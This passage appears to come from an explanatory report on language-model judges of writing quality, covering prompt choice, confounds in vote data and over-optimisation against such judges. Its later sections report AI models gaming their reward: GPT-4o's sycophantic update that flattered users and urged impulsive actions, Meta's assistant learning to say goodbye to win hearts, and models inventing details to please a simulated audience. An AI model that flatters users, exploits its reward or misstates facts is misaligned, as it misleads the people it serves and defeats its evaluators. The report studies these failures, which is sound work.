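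In another version, Opus had to predict how the blog's readers would vote instead of judging quality, and to write a short assessment before scoring. Its correlation with the results was 0.82, higher than for the original version, though the difference could easily be chance (p of about 0.1). Philosophy bear suspects that this version predicts the contest better but is worse at recognising what an essay deserves. There is a little evidence for this, since it tended to give higher scores to essays on stereotypically masculine subjects, a preference that neither the readers nor the original version showed. This looks like a stereotype about the audience, and a developer who chose by correlation alone would have selected the version that had it.

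Stronger models may not always agree more with the crowd. Of the two original models, Opus is larger than Haiku but matched the readers slightly less well. Opus gave higher scores than Haiku to essays that experimented with form, and the readers were closer to Haiku on those essays. Opus may overrate such essays, or it may judge them better than most readers do, but either would lower its correlation with the readers.

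### Using experts to choose

Botas suggested using philosophers' grades, and Philosophy bear would also like to check the models against better judges than the crowd. These would be 10 to 20 people whose collective judgment the contest's readers would trust more than their own.

A fairly small number of expert grades could correctly rank judge A first, which no amount of karma would do. Suppose experts' grades have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and are unaffected by the confounds. Judge A would then have a correlation of 0.56 with the grades, and judge B would have 0.35. About 110 graded posts per judge would make this difference statistically significant, even if each judge were tested on a separate sample.

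However, real experts have their own biases, and small samples can't show which of two similar prompts is better. *Grant Proposal* describes a pilot in which GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings of 55 research papers correlated with human evaluators' ratings at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they rated. The project team warn that they haven't carefully checked these results. With 55 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, which is small enough to show that one judge is much better than another but too large to guide small changes to a prompt.

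Raters' answers can also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer rating questions without having a settled opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgments about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. They expect fewer problems where one answer is clearly better.

Which judge looks best can also depend on how researchers collect and compare ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined tasks where more than one rating could be right, and found that the judges that ranked best under one measure of agreement with people could be among the worst under another. This happens partly because people and models settle ambiguous cases differently when they have to give a single answer. A developer who uses experts therefore still has to decide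 whether to ask for one rating or allow several.

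## How much do the prompt and the model change what is measured?

Before comparing a judge with votes or experts' grades, a developer has to decide whether to ask it how good a text is or how many votes the text will get. The answers often agree because readers reward good writing, but a judge that is good at one task may be poor at the other.

### Judging quality and predicting votes

Suppose two people answer the same writing prompt. One writes a slow, carefully built story about a funeral, and the other writes a short joke with a surprise ending. If a developer asks a model which is better written, it will probably compare qualities like imagery, structure and depth, and it may choose the funeral story. If the developer asks which will get more upvotes, the model can also use information about the forum, for example that people there read quickly and enjoy a twist. It may then choose the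 joke, even if it would rate the funeral story as better written.

In the model K = aQ + bX + e, a judge given a quality prompt is told to estimate Q, while a judge given a vote-prediction prompt is told to estimate K. The best estimate of K combines quality with every confound the judge can detect. Scores from the vote-prediction prompt may therefore agree better with votes but measure quality less well, like the best predictor of karma in the earlier example.

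Models are imperfect at both judging quality and predicting votes, so a vote-prediction prompt isn't always the worse measure of quality. A model may favor writing that neither experts nor ordinary readers prefer, such as ornate prose, and asking it how readers would vote could reduce that bias. If quality means how much readers enjoy a story, predicting votes may be the more direct measure. It seems less likely to help with judging whether an argument is sound, since most voters can't check.

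There is little direct evidence on how much the prompt and the model change what is measured. In the book review contest, Claude Opus agreed more closely with readers when it was asked to predict their votes, though this could be chance. On the EA Forum, prompts about quality and controversy produced scores with different patterns of correlation.

Changing a single word in the prompt can change the result. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell a story from a ruined copy of that story. In a pilot, the test worked when the prompt asked which text was "better" but failed when it asked which was "more creative". Some of the judges were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so ordinary chatbots may be less sensitive to wording.

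### LitBench's six prompts

Fein and colleagues had six candidate prompts, three about the writing itself and three asking for predicted upvotes. Of the prompts about the writing, one lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as criteria, another lists originality, imagery, emotional impact, coherence and technical skill, and the third asks only about "creative writing quality". Of the upvote prompts, one gives no criteria, and the other two describe what Reddit's readers tend to like, including clever twists.

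Both kinds of prompt include originality, emotional impact and technical quality among their criteria, so they may lead to the same verdict on most pairs. The verdicts should differ most when one text has a cleverer ending and the other has, say, better imagery. The longer vote-prediction prompts also give the model the researchers' ideas about Reddit's taste. If those prompts did best, the reason could be this extra information rather than the instruction to predict votes.

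The team chose the prompt that agreed best with votes for each model family, but tested only a mid-range model from that family. They don't report the six scores or which prompts won, so it is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% measures how well it judges writing or how well it predicts upvotes. Different families may also have received different questions, and part of a gap between a Claude model and a GPT model could then come from the prompt.

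The 500 pairs in that test are also too few to separate similar prompts reliably. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error on each prompt's score is about four points, although testing every prompt on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The team also tried software that rewrites prompts automatically, but it made the judges less accurate.

### Zero-shot accuracy and written reasons

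The table shows how often each zero-shot judge picked the story with more upvotes.

| Model | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 58.1% |

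Comparisons between models in the same family are the most informative because those models shared a prompt. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.1 mini by seven points, so the model matters even when the prompt stays the same. The two smallest models did only modestly better than guessing.

All these judges had to explain their reasoning before choosing, but longer explanations did not bring higher accuracy. Gemma's explanations were more than three times as long as DeepSeek-R1's, but Gemma was less accurate. Judges were almost 15 points more accurate when their explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. Thinking about plot may help a judge, but pairs with an obvious difference in plot may also be easier to judge.

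Trained judges were less accurate when they wrote out their reasons. The best generative judge reached almost 78% accuracy when it wrote only "A" or "B", but 72% when trained to give its reasoning first. Larger reasoning judges were more accurate, reaching 74% in a comparison of model sizes.

Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. The source of the reasoning may matter too, because the judges were trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. The judges may have learned its preferences along with its way of explaining. The paper reports no zero-shot results without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a zero-shot judge should explain its choices.

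*EnGRICH* supports the idea that the source of the reasons matters. Training Gemma 3 to imitate human critiques lowered its LitBench accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%. The full method, which also rewards a judge for covering the points a good critique should make, reached 69.6%, compared with 67.2% without that reward. Reasoning can therefore help a judge predict votes on stories, provided the training favours relevant reasons.

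### Newer models on other tasks

For the leading models of 2026, the best evidence comes from other tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with three levels of detail in the prompt and four rating scales. They had the models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were, then compared the ratings with those of paid raters.

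The choice of model had the largest effect. More detailed prompts made almost no difference to ratings of positive and negative feeling, but they improved agreement with people on toxicity, where the human raters agreed less with one another. Prompt wording may therefore matter more for subjective qualities, such as good storytelling. Changing only the rating scale shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. If every text's rating moves by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a site that promotes every post rated above 5 would promote a different number of posts.

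The same models also checked 600 answers against the known correct ones. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and reducing their reasoning effort changed little. But judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistakes. With detailed prompts, the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Changing the model shifted that share by up to 56.1 points. These shares are imprecise because a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600.

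Two story judges that each agree with 70% of votes could still disagree about which stories are good. Overall agreement can also hide differences in bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three had a bias related to response length, while the fourth, a reward model called Skywork, did not.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a verdict may change after the prompt is reworded even if the wording had no effect. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separate the effect of wording from this randomness by running each prompt several times with the texts in both orders. If two runs of one prompt disagree as often as runs of two different prompts, there is no sign that the wording matters. When the researchers lowered a Qwen model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness,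 its repeated verdicts became more consistent, but their estimate of the wording's effect rose almost fivefold. A judge can therefore give very stable verdicts that still depend heavily on how the developer phrased the question.

### Quality and engagement on Weibo

The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach notes to posts that may be misleading. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the quality of these notes and, as a separate task, predict their engagement. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how closely a model links quality with engagement.

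Six experienced users of the notes system rated the quality of the test notes from 1 to 5 on relevance, supporting evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The researchers measured engagement as the logarithm of total likes, comments and reposts, so that a few very popular notes would not dominate. The correlation between the averaged quality ratings and engagement was −0.006. With about 1,800 notes, the margin of error is roughly 0.05, so any overall linear relationship must be very weak.

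| Model | Its quality ratings and its engagement predictions | Its quality ratings and people's ratings | Its engagement predictions and actual engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.316 | 0.211 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.274 | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | −0.048 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.085 | 0.206 | −0.172 |

All the figures are correlations. In the first column, three of the four models predicted noticeably more engagement for notes they rated as better. Perhaps they had learned that good posts do well on other sites, or perhaps a general impression of each note affected both answers. But even with a correlation of 0.316, one set of scores explains only about 10% of the variation in the other, so changing the question did change what the models measured.

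The models did poorly on both tasks. They also rated the notes lower than people did, especially on evidence and objectivity, where GPT-6 Astra's scores were about 1.7 and 1.6 points lower on the five-point scale. The users who rated the notes may have been generous, or the models may have marked notes down for lacking evidence that a short note has no room for.

The near-zero correlation may not apply to all notes. Most of the notes in the comparison had already passed Weibo's review, which probably removed some of the worst. A narrower range of quality makes any relationship harder to detect. The researchers also didn't know how many people saw each note, so they couldn't rule out that good notes get more likes per reader but reach fewer readers.

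Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, helped far more with engagement than with quality. The researchers trained a small Qwen model separately for each task. Its correlation with people's quality ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.22, while its correlation with actual engagement rose from 0.05 to 0.77. The same Qwen model produced the quality labels for training, using a prompt that researchers had tuned to match human ratings, and people checked only some of the labels. This may have limited the improvement on quality.

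A much simpler program that used only character patterns in the text reached 0.76 on engagement. It probably learned to recognise popular subjects and types of note rather than to judge whether the evidence was convincing, since average engagement differed greatly between types while average quality did not. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with engagement would prefer this program to GPT-6 Astra, although nothing suggests that the program can find good notes. Fan and colleagues report the link between quality and engagement only for models without task-specific training, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning removed the mistaken link.

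### What a judge notices and how much it matters

Judges can disagree because they notice different things in a text or because they give the same things different weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets, including SHP, the set of Reddit votes. Twenty-one models chose the better response in each pair and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as humour, clarity and factual accuracy.

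The main analysis left out two small models that often chose a response because of its position. Even when two of the remaining judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair about a home workout, eight judges preferred response A and eleven preferred response B, yet all nineteen rated B more specific. Almost all also rated A more insightful, so they seem to have weighted the two qualities differently.

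The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates the agreement. It counts only comparisons in which both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped positions, about 22% of the total. With a single answer from each judge, agreement was 69.5%. Judges also agreed less about some of the most important attributes. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness.

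To estimate how much each attribute matters to a judge, the team used a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is +1 if A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent answer. Each w is that attribute's weight, and b is a constant.

Suppose story A is funnier, story B is more insightful, and b is 0. With a weight of 0.4 on humour and 1.0 on insight, the sum is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, which gives A a 35% chance of winning. If the weights are 1.0 and 0.3 instead, the sum is 0.7 and A's chance is 67%. The verdict reverses even though the judge's assessment of each story's humour and insight is the same. Switching from a quality prompt to a vote-prediction prompt might similarly shift weight toward whatever the audience rewards.

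Cao and colleagues used this formula to adapt judges without changing the models. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. This raised average accuracy on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. The next table compares the method with fine-tuning for four of the judges.

| Judge | No adaptation | Fine-tuned, 256 pairs per dataset | New weights, 256 pairs per dataset | Fine-tuned, all pairs | New weights, all pairs |
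|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

New weights worked better than fine-tuning when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges with all 35,156 training pairs. Fine-tuning can also change what a judge detects, though it probably needs more examples to do this. On these datasets, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters matched the largest unadapted judge, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 72.7%.

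Putting the criteria in the prompt helped less than fitting weights to them. For each dataset and judge, the team listed the six most important attributes in a rubric. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points, while fitting weights to the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points. A rubric lists what to consider but doesn't specify what to do when the criteria conflict. Fitted weights require more calls to the model, though, because comparing two texts on all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls. Using six attributes takes 12 calls and, for these four judges, gave most of the improvement.

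These gains show that the judge agrees more with the labels, whatever the labels measure. Fitting the weights to Reddit votes would bring a judge's scores closer to the preferences of Reddit's voters, including any preference for jokes. But a developer can read the weights and see how much humour counts, which is much harder with a fine-tuned model.

### Hiding the author, the votes and the date

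The information that accompanies a text can also change what a judge measures. A judge that sees the vote count can follow it, and one that sees a famous name may rate the text higher because of it. Developers can tell a judge to ignore such things. For example, the main prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tells the judge not to let length affect its verdict and not to favour certain assistants' names. But a judge may not follow these instructions. Removing a name from the input prevents the judge from using it directly. Length is harder to hide because it is part of the text.

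Removing labels such as the score, author and date doesn't always remove the information, because the text may reveal it too. An author may have edited a story to thank readers for thousands of upvotes, or ended it with a link to a personal page. A reference to a recent event can reveal the date. Comments are a bigger problem because they show directly how readers reacted. Developers therefore have to clean the text as well as remove the labels.

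An author's fame can bias a judge trained on votes even if the judge never sees the author's name, because fame has already affected the votes. Suppose that 10% of stories are by famous authors, whose names bring 50 extra votes, and that 60% of their stories are in the first person, compared with 20% of everyone else's. Famous authors wrote 25% of the first-person stories but only about 5% of the others. Even if readers don't care about narration, first-person stories will get about 10 more votes on average than other stories (50 × 0.20), and a judge that can't see the names will learn to prefer them.

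The same can happen with the date. If writers posted more jokes in years when the forum had more readers, jokes will have more votes, and a judge trained without dates may learn to favor jokes. Hiding the date prevents the judge from using it directly but doesn't correct the labels. Pairing stories from the same prompt and applying the timing rule address part of this problem before training begins.

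Hiding information can also remove useful evidence. A judge needs the publication date to assess whether an idea was new, and an author's record may help it assess whether to trust a factual claim. Whether to hide a detail depends on what the judge is rating. A story's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it is best to leave out the author's name.

### Texts the model remembers

A judge's training may have given it information about a text's popularity, even if the prompt contains only the text. Language models train on huge collections of web pages, which can include forum posts with their scores. People also copy and quote popular texts more often, so those texts are more likely to appear many times in the training data. The judge could then favour a story because of that repetition, even if it has not memorised the vote count.

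Remembering even a few winners could noticeably raise a judge's accuracy. If a judge remembered the winner in one pair out of ten and was right on 70% of the rest, its accuracy would be 73% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7). That three-point rise is as large as the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LitBench. There is no evidence that memory caused that gap, but accuracy figures alone couldn't rule it out.

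Fein and colleagues reduced this risk by testing only on stories from 2023 or later, but they chose their prompts using older stories. A prompt that asks for a vote prediction is more likely to draw out what a model has memorized about popularity, so that kind of prompt could have had an unfair advantage at that stage. If so, the chosen prompt might not have been the best one for new stories.

Developers can check whether a judge is relying on memory by comparing its accuracy on texts from before and after its training data ends, as Botas did on the EA Forum. The two groups should otherwise be similar, because a forum's topics and voters change over time. New texts need a few weeks to collect votes. The judge should also have no access to web search, which would let it look up the score. In the safest test, the developer records the judge's scores for unpublished texts before readers vote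 on them.

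## What goes wrong when a system is optimised to please such a judge?

Most of the tests described so far used texts whose writers had no reason to please the judge. This changes when a developer uses the judge's scores to decide what a system produces. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n candidates and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The developer can also train the model with the score as a reward, often over thousands of steps, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Over-optimisation means pushing the score so far that the target quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking means that a model gets high scores by exploiting a quirk of the judge instead of producing better work.

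### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy contains noise, and the winner's curse is an example of it. If karma has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a post three standard deviations above average in karma will typically be only 1.5 above average in quality. The selected posts are still better than average, however. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which explains the same four variants, suggests that this one is the easiest to deal with, because we can allow for luck by discounting high scores.

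Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes texts outside the range where the proxy worked. Stories with a few jokes may get more votes than stories with none, and a judge trained on those votes learns that jokes help. A model trained to please the judge may then put a joke in every sentence. The judge may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line where the true relationship levels off and then falls. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, for example when readers start to see a funny story as spam. *Embedded Agency* says that this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning, because the system behaves well until it leaves the familiar range.

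Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the measure, or on something connected to it, without improving the goal. Good posts tend to start discussions, so the number of comments is some evidence of quality. If a model learns to end every post with a provocative question, its posts will get more comments without being any better. Good posts also tend to get more shares, which bring in votes. If a developer arranges the same number of shares for every post, votes become less informative about which posts are good. This can happen even if the developer understood the original relationship perfectly, because the intervention changes it.

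Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If a site announces that it will promote whatever a judge scores highly, writers will look for phrases that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. If a site pays authors for each upvote, groups of them may similarly start trading votes. Training a model can produce much the same result without any such motives, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward.

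### When selection lowers quality

Optimising for a judge can waste effort or make the texts worse. Which of these happens depends largely on how quality and the confounds are related among the texts the system can choose from. The judge's score can be written as

J = w_Q·Q + w_X·X + noise

Here w_Q and w_X show how strongly the score depends on quality and on the confounds. The scale is the same as in the model of karma, and the noise is again unrelated to Q and X. If ρ is the correlation between quality and the confounds among the candidates, the average of J × Q is

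w_Q + ρ·w_X

If everything follows a bell curve, selecting texts with high scores changes average quality in proportion to this sum. Dividing the sum by the standard deviation of J gives the judge's correlation with quality. The expected change in quality is that correlation multiplied by how many standard deviations the winner scores above the average.

Suppose a judge trained on votes weights quality at 0.3 and confounds at 0.7. The table shows what happens when the judge picks the candidate it scores highest out of 16, with noise left out for simplicity. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

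| ρ among the candidates | w_Q + ρ·w_X | Judge's correlation with quality | Change in quality | Change in confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.51 | 0.61 | +1.07 | +1.66 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.39 | +0.70 | +1.62 |
| −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.37 | +1.60 |

The changes are in standard deviations, and a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.77. When ρ is 0, selection still raises quality, but it mostly favours the confounds. When ρ is −0.6, the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random. Generating more candidates then increases the loss, from about 0.22 with 4 candidates to about 0.49 with 64. For this judge, selection lowers quality when ρ is below −0.43, which is −w_Q/w_X.

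All three rows describe the same judge. A developer could test it on a forum where good posts also tend to have popular features and find a correlation of 0.61 with experts' grades. The developer could not tell from that test that the correlation would be −0.21 on the candidates the judge was later used on.

ρ can be negative because space is limited. A title has room for perhaps ten words, and words that make it more dramatic often make it less accurate. Optimisation can also make ρ negative. After enough training, a model's responses may all get about the same score, and among texts with equal scores, those that gain more from confounds must gain less from quality. Selecting for a high score may therefore improve quality at first and reduce it later.

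The calculation also assumes bell curves, which make very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure differs from the true goal by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

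Even rare errors by the judge can decide which text wins when there are many candidates. Suppose one text in 500 contains an odd phrase to which the judge gives an absurdly high score. The chance that at least one candidate contains the phrase is less than 1% with four candidates, but about 86% with 1,000. If one does, a text with the phrase will win. If such texts are of average quality, the selection achieves nothing, and if they are worse than average, it does harm.

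A vote-trained judge can still be useful for moderate selection, as Fein and colleagues' small but positive result with new readers suggests.

### Meta's heart reactions

The most detailed public account of training a chatbot on engagement is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It uses the heart reactions that people can add to messages from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Hearts are most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and users' bond with the AI, and people often use them to end a chat on a friendly note.

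The researchers chose hearts partly because they were related to retention, meaning that a new user was still active in the second week. Users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, after adjustment for factors such as the number of prompts. A 10-point increase in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down reactions went with 7% lower odds.

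They then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on a million responses, 10% of which had hearts. The judge read up to ten turns of the conversation and estimated the chance that the latest response would get a heart. In pairs where only one response had a heart, it scored that response higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried them.

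The main experiment compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were trained using a helpfulness judge with a weight of 0.7 and a safety judge with a weight of 0.3, both trained on labels from paid annotators. Only the weight on the heart judge differed, at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four responses and training reinforced the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

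| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is clearly real, with a margin of error of about nine points. The 9.7% rise has a similar margin, so it could be from about 1% to 19%. Both margins are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. A 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

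Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because scores from a judge trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no natural zero. It makes more sense to convert the score gaps into preference rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.25 implies that about 56% of the time, the helpfulness judge would prefer a typical response from the version with no weight on hearts to one from a version with some weight. A gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. By this measure the loss was modest. The increase in unsafe responses was also small, and no larger at the higher weight.

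The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and were more likely to close the conversation, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye each time.

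Han and colleagues saw this sort of repetition only at the higher weight. But the version with a weight of 0.1 already used "bye" almost three times as often as the version with a weight of zero, so the pressure seems to have been present at the lower weight too, with a less obvious effect.

### How an accurate predictor can be a bad target

In Meta's training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. This is probably because satisfied users ended the conversation, the assistant said goodbye, and some users added a heart. Satisfaction would then have caused both the farewell and the heart. Saying goodbye sooner doesn't make users more satisfied, so this looks like a case of causal Goodhart.

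The judge remained a fairly good predictor of hearts after this training. Its average scores for the two new versions were 18% and 33% higher than for the version with no weight on hearts, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The larger problem was that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good response. The correlation of 0.95 couldn't reveal this because it only compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. The researchers also found that the judge was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and advised against using it alone.

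The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. With only ten versions, its confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. None of the ten had been trained directly to win hearts, so they differed only in more ordinary ways.

Averaging over 10,000 prompts can hide errors that training exploits. When 0.72% of messages contain "bye" and get twice as many hearts as others, they raise the overall rate by only about 0.7%, which is too small to notice when comparing two versions. But training compares individual responses to the same prompt, and there the judge may favour the one containing "bye". If that happens over thousands of steps, a feature that hardly affected the average can become common.

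The link between hearts and retention is another weak point. The average heart rate is 0.1%, so a 10-percentage-point increase would be enormous. The 28% rise amounts to 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02% if the same relationship held. That estimate also assumes that giving hearts causes people to stay, but satisfied users may be more likely to do both. Han and colleagues suggest trying retention and trust as signals in future, but note that long-term signals are harder to predict.

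### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

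The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Other changes affected the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

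The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before its release, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user test couldn't provide an independent check on the new reward because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on it. Only the experts looked at something other than users' immediate approval, but there were few of them and they had no numbers to support their view.

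OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and changed several things at once, whereas Meta varied a single weight. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see the episode, although its admission that it overruled its own testers isn't especially flattering. In both cases, rewarding a chatbot for quick signs of approval made it more pleasant and, in some respects, less useful.

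### Writing for the voters of Hacker News

People had tried the same approach on forum posts before these cases became public. In 2024, Kyle Corbitt, founder of the AI company OpenPipe, set out to build a model that could write successful posts for Hacker News, a site where readers vote on links to technology stories. He first trained a judge, which he describes in *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time*, on 114,000 stories to predict a story's upvotes from its title, web address, date and content. The next step was to reward a model for writing posts that this judge scored highly.

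Giving the judge the date and web address was sensible because it can then attribute some of a story's votes to the time of posting or the website's popularity rather than to the title. A model that writes titles can't change either of these, so it can't easily use them to raise its score.

The title is a riskier target because people on Hacker News see it before they read the story, so it affects how many of them click. If a model rewrites the title and the story stays the same, any extra votes come from presentation. A clearer title would be a real improvement, but the judge would also give a higher score to one that exaggerates.

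A judge that has only a post's title can be imprecise, as a later predictor shows. In *Social Media Success Prediction*, Dubach reports that 62% of the posts in his model's top-scored tenth reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the rate for posts chosen at random. The model is useful for guessing which posts will do well, but more than a third of the posts in that tenth fell short because it had no information about the timing, the news cycle or who submitted the post. Dubach's earlier results had looked too good because he split the posts at random, which put similar stories in both the training and the test data. The flaw became apparent when he tested on later posts.

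### Optimising for a simulated audience

A developer with no votes to train on can ask a language model to play the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn to please such an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

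For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tried both methods on two small 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

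After training with text feedback, the models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. The researchers then had GPT-4o check each message for problems, such as claims that the original product description or article didn't support.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
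| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave 80 deaths, while the article reported at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so an invented detail could make a message more appealing without any risk of discovery. A judge that scores research ideas from abstracts alone has the same weakness.

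The paper's headline figures make the pattern look more consistent than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is a win rate 6.3 percentage points above 50%, and the rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The abstract's election figures also pair one model's gain in votes with another's increase in disinformation. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is accurate for Qwen, but Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% under the same method.

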